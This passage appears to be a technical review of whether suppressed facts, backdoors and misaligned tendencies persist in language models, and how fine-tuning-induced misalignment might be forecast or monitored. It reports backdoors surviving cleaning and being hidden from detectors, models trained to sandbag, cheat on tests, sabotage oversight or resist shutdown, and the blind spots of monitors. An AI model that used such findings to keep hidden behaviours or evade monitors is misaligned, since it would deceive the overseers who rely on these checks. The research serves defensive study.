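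O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind in *Deep Ignorance*, pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after filtering out documents related to biological weapons. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such material, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

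The difference from the 350 steps in the smaller study is smaller than it seems, because the steps were of very different sizes. The 350 steps covered 92 million tokens on the missing subject, about 263,000 per step. The 10,000 steps covered 305 million, or about 30,000 per step. The second test therefore ran for about 29 times as many steps but only about three times as many tokens. It also measured answers to questions, which may improve later than text prediction does.

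Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly restored biological knowledge in models protected by circuit breaking, a method that redirects the activations for harmful text to be at right angles to their original directions. It did not restore that knowledge in the filtered models. The Wikipedia text didn't contain the relevant biology, so it can't have taught the missing facts, and the circuit-broken models must still have had them.

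A filtered model can still use information about the missing subject when it is supplied. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, their filtered models did well, so the models evidently lacked only the stored facts. These comparisons therefore measure how much training it takes to add facts to a model that already has most of the features needed to represent them. Building those features as well would presumably take more.

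The result also holds outside language, in models that predict how mutations affect proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares a model pretrained without viral proteins to an unfiltered one. On viral proteins, the filtered model's predictions had a rank correlation with laboratory measurements that was 0.116 lower. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on data that included some viral proteins, the gap was still 0.063. It closed when the filtered model trained on the withheld proteins before fine-tuning.

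### Facts and tendencies

Filtering pretraining data works less well against toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that this is because a tendency such as toxicity doesn't need precise knowledge, while a scientific fact may appear in only a few documents.

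The persona experiments support this explanation because they suggest that fine-tuning can produce a hostile assistant from features the model already uses to represent other characters. Filtering out the worst examples would probably not remove those features. In that case, a model that never behaved badly would learn to do so almost as quickly as one whose bad behaviour had only been suppressed, and a relearning test would show little difference between them, even though fine-tuning used existing structure in both.

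A large gap between the two models is therefore good evidence that the suppressed model retained a fact. If the suppressed behaviour is a tendency, a small gap could mean either that suppression erased everything specific to it or that it never relied on much that was specific to it.

### Why LoRA leaves backdoors in place

Similarly, a defender who has removed every visible sign of a backdoor still needs to know whether it could return. Fine-tuning on clean data often fails to remove a backdoor, especially with LoRA. If the clean data never activate the units behind the backdoor, the gradient does not directly push them to change. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) analyses how a clean update could nevertheless overpower a backdoor.

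They consider a linear classifier with poisoned weights W and a LoRA update ΔW, scaled by s. On an input that activates the backdoor, the correct label wins if

s > (ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)) · (σ_W / σ_Δ)

Here σ_W and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of W and ΔW. The term ρ_bd measures how strongly the backdoor favours the wrong label, ρ_cl how strongly the update favours the right one, and ρ_tr how much the trigger can interfere with the update. (The paper assumes only a minimum for the backdoor's strength, but the guarantee needs a maximum, so ρ_bd should be read as the actual strength.)

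If ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_cl − ρ_tr is 0.25 and W's largest singular value is 20 times the update's, then s must exceed 40. In the BERT and RoBERTa models that Luong and Chen examined, LoRA updates were far weaker than the pretrained weights. The updates were also poorly aligned with the clean task, partly because the poisoned models were already good at it. One had 86% accuracy before any fine-tuning, which left little error for the update to correct. Luong and Chen conclude that weakness and poor alignment matter more than low rank itself.

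Even when the condition holds, the update leaves the poisoned part of W unchanged and only outweighs it, as DPO does with toxicity. A model that passes this test may therefore still contain the whole backdoor.

### Cleaned adapters that relearn too fast

Some defenders try to remove the backdoor from the weights instead. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the weight changes from poisoned and clean fine-tuning. Most of the leading directions matched, but at least one was nearly perpendicular to anything in the clean update. Removing such directions stopped the backdoor. An update made up only of those directions produced only a weak backdoor, so the full backdoor also relied on directions that served the ordinary task.

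Fu and Gao (2026) write in *Suppression Is Not Erasure* that tests of this and similar defences have checked only whether the cleaned model still shows the backdoor. They added a relearning test, using a suspect LoRA adapter for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. Removing one output direction from each of the adapter's matrices cut the backdoor's success rate from 60.4% to zero. They then retrained the cleaned model, and several controls, on a few examples of the backdoor.

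| Starting point | Success after one pass | After two passes | Loss in the first pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned adapter | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| Base model without an adapter | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
| Poisoned adapter with its directions randomly rotated | 0% | 100% | 2.369 |
| Adapter after six rounds of cleaning | 0% | 100% | 1.978 |
| Adapter trained only on harmless data | 0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |

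The cleaned adapter regained the backdoor one pass sooner than the base model learned it. One pass is a coarse measure, and these success rates come from only 12 prompts, so the loss is more informative. The cleaned model's loss on the backdoor examples was far lower than the base model's. The difference is even larger when the cleaned model is compared with the harmless adapter, which is arguably the better control because the poisoned adapter had also trained on a large set of harmless examples.

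Fu and Gao offer two explanations, the first of which applies when the cleaned adapter itself is trained further. Its matrix A still responds to the trigger, but B's output no longer has a component along the removed direction u. The gradient that would restore this connection is proportional to the average of (u·g)(Az)ᵀ, where g is the gradient at the layer's output and z is the layer's input. This average is generally not zero, so the connection is in the same state as unit 2 in the three-unit network. In their measurements, the removed direction's share of the squared gradient was about 31 times what a random direction would receive.

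That can't explain the results in the table, however. In those runs, the researchers merged the cleaned adapter into the base model's weights before training a new one, so the old A no longer existed separately. Their second explanation fits better. One round of cleaning left the adapter's response to the trigger at 58% of its original size. Six rounds reduced it to 12%, and success after the first pass fell from 100% to zero.

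More cleaning also shrinks the adapter, but two controls make it unlikely that the smaller size alone slowed relearning. Adding random noise to the poisoned adapter more than doubled its size, and the backdoor still returned quickly. Randomly rotating the adapter's directions kept its size the same, but it then relearned the backdoor no faster than the base model. The particular directions left in the weights, rather than the adapter's size, therefore helped the backdoor return.

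Fu and Gao consider the head start gone after six rounds. A little of it seems to have remained, since the loss of 1.978 is still below the values for the base model and the scrambled adapters. A success rate can reach zero while some of the structure survives, both in relearning tests and in tests of the cleaned model.

The harmless adapter's resistance shows that relearning speed also depends on what else a model has learned. Training on harmless answers raised the loss on the backdoor examples above the base model's. When the researchers randomly rotated this adapter's directions, the loss fell to 2.309 and the extra resistance disappeared. So even if a cleaned model relearned a backdoor no faster than its base model, some of the backdoor might have survived while the model's other training hid its effect.

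### What planted dormancy can prove

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) showed in *Watch Your Steps* that someone can prepare a model so that ordinary fine-tuning by an unsuspecting user switches on a hidden behaviour. Together with backdoors and password-locked models, this shows that a network can hold a complete behaviour that its normal outputs don't reveal, and that later training can bring it out.

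These cases don't prove that pretraining produces suppressed behaviours on its own. In each one, somebody trained the behaviour into the model and also trained the model not to show it under normal conditions, and pretraining has no comparable objective.

Toxicity and unlearned facts are more natural examples, since both came from pretraining. But the models expressed both until fine-tuning suppressed them. They are good evidence that fine-tuning can hide a working representation and that more fine-tuning can restore it. Relearning tests can't show whether pretraining also leaves behind representations that were never used, because the tests need a behaviour that the model once had.

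## Whether unused structure can forecast a change in behaviour

Relearning tests look back at behaviour a model once had. A developer who is about to fine-tune a model has the opposite problem, because the worrying behaviour may be one the model has never shown. How much warning the model's internals can give depends on what the developer has to work with:

- Before choosing any training data, the developer has only the base model.
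- Before training starts, the developer has the base model and the training data.
- During training, the developer can also compare each checkpoint with the base model.

Only the first two cases require a forecast in the strict sense. In the third, the developer is trying to detect a change that has already begun, ideally before it appears in the outputs.

### The base model on its own

Inspecting the base model can show at most which changes in behaviour would be easy to make. Fine-tuning uses only features that help reduce the model's errors on the fine-tuning data, so the same base model can end up giving careful or reckless medical advice, and nothing in it beforehand determines which.

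*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used linear probes to predict people's preferences between answers from a model's activations. Accuracy was 75 to 80% on one dataset and 58 to 62% on another, where human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time. Preference training usually changed these figures by less than 3%, so the pretrained models already encoded most of what the probes needed. But a probe that separates preferred answers from rejected ones works just as well with the labels swapped, so finding this information in a base model doesn't show whether training will make the model follow people's preferences or go against them.

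Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced a direction for evil that is present almost from the start of pretraining, so its presence also can't predict a change in character that happens only in some training runs.

### Why most alarms would be false

The number of features makes the problem worse. Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 features, the size Galichin and colleagues used, and fine-tuning will later recruit 10 of them. A monitor that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 655 false alarms, so only 9 of its roughly 664 flags, or 1.4%, would be right. For half its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one in 7,300 of the features that fine-tuning won't recruit.

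Knowing the training data narrows the search. Suppose the developer first discards every feature unrelated to the base model's errors on that data, leaving 500 candidates, including all 10 that matter.

| | All features | Candidates chosen using the data |
|---|---|---|
| Features searched | 65,536 | 500 |
| Recruited features caught | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| False alarms | 655 | 5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.4% | about 65% |

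Most of the monitor's flags are now right, although the monitor itself is no better. The numbers are invented. The higher share of correct flags depends on the first step keeping the right features, because the monitor cannot flag features the developer has discarded.

### Projecting the training data onto persona directions

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to monitor, predict and reduce changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. To score a dataset, a researcher extracts a direction for a trait such as dishonesty from the base model, runs the training answers through that model, and measures how far their average activation extends along the direction. The model's own answers to the same prompts are a natural baseline because the score is meant to predict what training would add.

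This kind of score covers only traits for which somebody has extracted a direction, and averaging can hide a small amount of bad data. If bad answers score 2 units higher than good ones, making 5% of the answers bad raises the average by only 0.1. The projection can also miss important differences between datasets. In Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiments with false facts, two datasets scored similarly on eight persona vectors but caused different amounts of misalignment.

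### Injecting the data into the base model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to simulate the effect of training without choosing a trait in advance. They ran each training example through the base model, took the activation at its last token, and averaged these over the dataset to get a vector h̄ for each layer. They then added the average to the model's activations while it answered test questions:

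ã = a + αh̄

Here α sets the strength. The share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour is the forecast.

Their main test used datasets that make a model favour something the text never mentions. For Qwen3-14B, the percentages of answers naming the favoured item were:

| Favoured item | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
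| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts were close for pandas and the UK, but far too low for Reagan and in the wrong direction for New York. Training on ordinary data also cut the New York figure, to 0.8%, so that drop seems to come from fine-tuning in general, an effect the injected average doesn't capture. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the forecast for pandas was 23.2%, but training produced 63.4%. Neither a keyword search of the data nor a review by GPT-4o found any of these preferences, so the internal method detected something these checks missed.

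It did less well on safety. Training on each of four datasets made Qwen3-14B slightly less safe, as forecast. But the forecasts were higher for both instruction-following datasets than for both code datasets, while the actual rates of unsafe answers were higher for both code datasets.

Even the good forecasts may overstate the method's accuracy. Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and used the best result as the prediction, but a developer would have to choose α before knowing the outcome. The method also doesn't account for how long training lasts. The Reagan forecast was about the same with 4 training examples as with 256 (15.6% and 16.6% at α = 1), but the actual training made three passes through 8,747 examples.

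The underestimates may have another cause, which the three-unit network illustrates. Injecting an average raises the values of hidden units but does not change the weights, so if fine-tuning works partly by building readouts for units like unit 2, injection will not reproduce that part of its effect. Nobody has tested whether this explains the Reagan result.

### Reading the first gradient step

A gradient registers both kinds of recruitment, since it includes the change to unit 2's readout and the change to the weight that feeds unit 3. Nadaf used it to make forecasts for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For each test prompt i, let Mᵢ be the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. If u is the first step the optimiser would take on a dataset, the forecast is

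Rᵢ = ∇Mᵢ · u

A positive value means the first step makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one. Across prompts, this value had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with how much M actually changed, even after 375 steps.

That mostly predicts which prompts' scores move easily, so it is a weaker forecast of misalignment than it sounds. Suppose one prompt's score tends to move by 10 and another's by 2, whatever the training data. A reading that captures this will correlate well with the outcome of every run without distinguishing a harmful dataset from a harmless one. Nadaf's readings for insecure code and for the same code framed as educational correlated at 0.99 across prompts. They differed in the expected direction, but the difference was only about 7% as large as what they had in common.

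The reading would be misleading as a danger score for whole datasets. After adjustment for gradient size, ordinary chat data scored 0.0233, higher than insecure code at 0.0192. The complete weight changes of three published misaligned models scored five to seven times lower than the first step on insecure code. There was also little difference in behaviour to forecast, since the insecure-code runs gave no more misaligned answers than the educational ones.

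### Describing the data with the model's features

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) had more success with preference data. They trained an SAE on the activations of a Llama-3.1-8B model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. They grouped the SAE's features into clusters and measured how much more active each cluster was on the chosen answers in the preference data than on the rejected ones. They predicted that DPO would shift each cluster's activity on the model's own answers in the same direction.

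They then ran DPO to test the forecast. Across clusters, it explained 90% of the variance in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). Forecasts for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), perhaps because many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The method also showed that training on the dataset made the model comply with some unsafe requests, and the trained model did score lower on safety.

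However, the test prompts came from the dataset used for training. The high R² therefore shows that DPO made answers to familiar prompts resemble the chosen answers, which is what DPO is meant to do. Forecasting emergent misalignment is harder because the behaviour appears on prompts unrelated to the training data.

It is also unclear how much the forecast depends on this model's internals. The method uses the SAE features to describe text and does not measure whether the model was using them. Bhalla and colleagues could test this by repeating the forecast with features from an unrelated model. If the new forecast worked equally well, the information would come from the data and not from anything particular to the original model.

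### Reading the data without looking inside the model

A forecaster can also ignore the model's internals and have an AI read the training data. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) test this in *Alignment Forecasting* with AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark of over 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase one kind of failure. They measured the failures with multiple-choice questions and reserved the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test.

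In their system, one AI investigates the dataset and writes a short report, and a second scores how coherently the data push towards each failure. A simple statistical model combines these scores with how often each failure appeared in other training runs and how often the target model already chose misaligned answers. The results are AUROC values, the probability that a randomly chosen case where the failure increased gets a higher score than one where it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

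| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Target model's rate of misaligned answers before training | 0.410 |
| How often this failure appeared in other runs | 0.713 |
| Both of the above | 0.736 |
| Both, plus the reading of the data | 0.797 |

Fitting the full system on somewhat more data raised its score to 0.801. AI models given only a sample of the data and a question scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast how training would change them scored 0.448, so they showed no sign of useful insight into those changes.

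The gap between 0.801 and 0.410 doesn't show that reading data works better than looking inside models, because no internal method has been tested on this benchmark. The 0.410 comes from a behavioural test of the base model, which Chen and colleagues used as the nearest substitute for the injection method. They couldn't run that method on proprietary models because it needs their activations. The score is also low partly because the benchmark counts increases, and a model that already fails often has a smaller measured increase.

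Their own analysis shows where such a method might help. Reading the data improved forecasts of which datasets would cause a given failure, raising AUROC from 0.700 to about 0.80. For a fixed dataset, it did not improve forecasts of which models and failures would be affected (0.841 with or without it). The system mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is. In the training runs, about 40% of the variation in outcomes remained after accounting for the failure, the dataset and the model separately. Some of that is noise, but the rest depends on how a particular model responds to particular data, and an internal method would be most useful if it could predict that part.

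Using the forecasts to clean data had mixed results. Removing the flagged rows from an ordinary chat dataset reduced misalignment on the multiple-choice questions for all four models tested, though mostly by very small amounts. For GPT-4.1, removing the same number of rows at random worked better. In longer open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, removing the flagged rows had no clear benefit over using all the data.

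Predicting behaviour by reading the training data can also fail when the data look ordinary. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used automated search to produce 6,575 datasets that read like ordinary training data but cause unexpected behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers predicted the side effects with 63% accuracy and a frontier AI model with 86%, where guessing gives 50%. This task was easier than the benchmark's because every dataset in the sample had a side effect. Datasets whose side effects neither people nor AI models can predict by reading would be a good test for internal methods, since a correct prediction could not come from the obvious content of the data.

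### Watching a model during training

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven directions while fine-tuning four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions represent traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, and were taken from the model before fine-tuning. Every ten steps, the researchers ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction. A statistical model fitted to earlier runs on other datasets used these seven measurements to predict the rate of misaligned answers. The monitor raised an alarm if the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

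On 468 checkpoints from three new datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of those with a measured rate above 6% and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the others. Its AUROC was 0.989. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised an alarm at or before the checkpoint where the measured rate crossed the threshold.

Most of those alarms probably came at the crossing rather than before it. An alarm before the crossing counts as a false alarm, and a 2.0% false-alarm rate across 251 safe checkpoints amounts to only about five. If both results describe the same version of the monitor, at least 15 of the 20 alarms gave no advance warning. In that case, the monitor is more a low-effort substitute for repeated behavioural testing than a forecast.

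The choice of datasets also made the main test easier. The dangerous runs used two datasets of bad advice, and the harmless ones used a dataset of number sequences, so a monitor could do well partly by telling advice from numbers. Nghiem and colleagues addressed this with matched harmful and harmless versions of a fourth dataset. Training on the harmless version also moved the activations substantially, but the pattern across the seven directions still distinguished it from harmful training. The researchers warn that the monitor may need recalibrating for a different training method. With full fine-tuning, for example, the total movement levelled off within ten steps, so its size no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed.

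A monitor fitted to a single overall misalignment rate could miss a large change in one behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on thirteen fine-tuning datasets and found that deception increased fairly consistently, while changes in other behaviours varied widely.

### Did the persona feature rise before behaviour did?

The best-known claim of an early warning comes from OpenAI's study of GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on mixtures of good and bad data and found that the toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the data were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment first appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

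This compares separate models trained on different mixtures, so it does not show the feature rising before behaviour changed within one training run. The model trained on 5% bad data scored 0% at the end of training, so on that measure the warning was a false alarm. The warning could still have been useful to someone checking the data, because the dataset did contain bad examples.

The same feature also became more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. That model also scored 0% on the main test for misalignment, but it showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests. In this case, the feature's increased activity was a sign of problems that the main test had missed.

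An internal measure can appear to change before behaviour does just because the behavioural test is coarse. If training raises the probability of a misaligned answer from 0.01% to 0.1%, a researcher who samples 400 answers still has a 67% chance of seeing no misaligned ones. A persona feature might register the change, but so might the probability the model assigns to a fixed misaligned answer, which Nadaf measured directly. An internal monitor should be compared with that kind of probability as well as with sampled answers.

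A warning that arrives only when the behaviour changes can still be useful if the developer has kept earlier checkpoints. In Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs, the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared was typically between steps 8 and 24 of 40. A developer could return to that checkpoint and lose little of the coding skill.

### Adapter signals that did not track misalignment

More general signs of change inside a model have been less reliable. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that a LoRA adapter turned sharply in a new direction around the time misalignment appeared, which suggested that developers could watch for the turn. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested this idea by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They also ran the reverse order, and used adapters of rank 1 and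 rank 32.

To detect turns, they compared the adapter's vector v at step t with its values five steps earlier and later:

cos(vₜ₊₅ − vₜ, vₜ₋₅ − vₜ)

The measure is −1 when the adapter is moving in a straight line and +1 when it has completely reversed. It spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not coincide with a change in misalignment. In later phases it rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less. Gradient size was no better a signal. It was generally lower during training on safe advice, and its one spike within a phase, also around step 200, did not mark the start of misalignment.

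The study also found a problem with the evidence that misalignment is easy to reverse. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice were enough to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again. OpenAI's researchers had similarly realigned GPT-4o in about 35 steps, and answer lengths are worth checking there too. A monitor calibrated on data like these might also learn to detect a change in answer length rather than a change in alignment.

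These results come from one model and mostly one dataset. They are evidence against treating any sudden turn in the weights as a sign of misalignment, since a turn in an adapter shows only that training has changed direction. They are much weaker evidence against persona monitors, which use a direction chosen for its connection to the behaviour.

### Comparing a suspect model with a matched reference

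Sometimes the person checking a model did not train it and has no earlier checkpoint. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on new prompts and add up the differences between their activations over the layers:

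s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ,reference(x) − hₗ,suspect(x)‖

If the ordinary prompts never trigger the hidden behaviour, the reference model should learn everything except that behaviour. The two models should then differ most on prompts that trigger it or come close.

The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts this way. They had planted a backdoor in one suspect model that made it quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter already stood out, so an auditor could get a clue without knowing the trigger. The method also worked on models trained to cheat on tests or to underperform deliberately. It was much weaker at detecting political censorship in a DeepSeek model.

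Haselhorst and colleagues report that they could detect the Harry Potter backdoor before it worked. While they were planting it, related prompts entered the top 5% within a few dozen steps, when the backdoor was still unreliable. But at that stage it often went off without the trigger, so the model's outputs had already changed. The top 5% also always contains about 26 of the 518 groups, even in a clean model, so an auditor would still have to sort through false leads.

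They also trained versions of the backdoor to avoid detection and concluded, correctly, that hiding it damages it. But an attacker might accept this damage, because one version still worked on 48% of the prompts meant to trigger it, while the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st, just outside the top 5%.

### Nobody seems to have monitored unused directions

No known study specifically monitors directions that have no effect on the model's output. Nghiem and colleagues chose the layer for their directions by how strongly steering there changed the model's answers, and OpenAI's researchers used the same criterion to pick the persona features. Some of these directions may be inactive in ordinary chat, but the model could already use all of them to affect its output. Activation matching compares whole activations, so it doesn't distinguish used directions from unused ones.

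The distinction affects what a monitor should measure. An activation monitor can detect when training recruits a dormant direction, because the value along it rises. But the value may hardly change when training recruits a disconnected direction, as with unit 2 in the three-unit network. To detect that, a researcher would have to ablate or steer along the direction at each checkpoint and measure how much the output changes.

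But once that test shows an effect, the direction is no longer output-inert. In the toy network, the output starts to change as soon as either kind of recruitment begins, so monitoring an unused direction gives no advance warning. In a real model, a warning could still come first if the behavioural test is too coarse to detect the early change, or if the behaviour needs several internal changes before it appears.

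Researchers could test whether unused directions forecast a change in behaviour by choosing a set of them before fine-tuning, along with a set of active directions along which activations vary by similar amounts. At every checkpoint, in both harmful and harmless training runs, they would measure each direction's effect on the model's output and the probabilities of a fixed set of misaligned answers. Monitoring the unused directions would be worth the extra work only if it gave earlier or more accurate warnings than monitoring the active directions and the answer probabilities.
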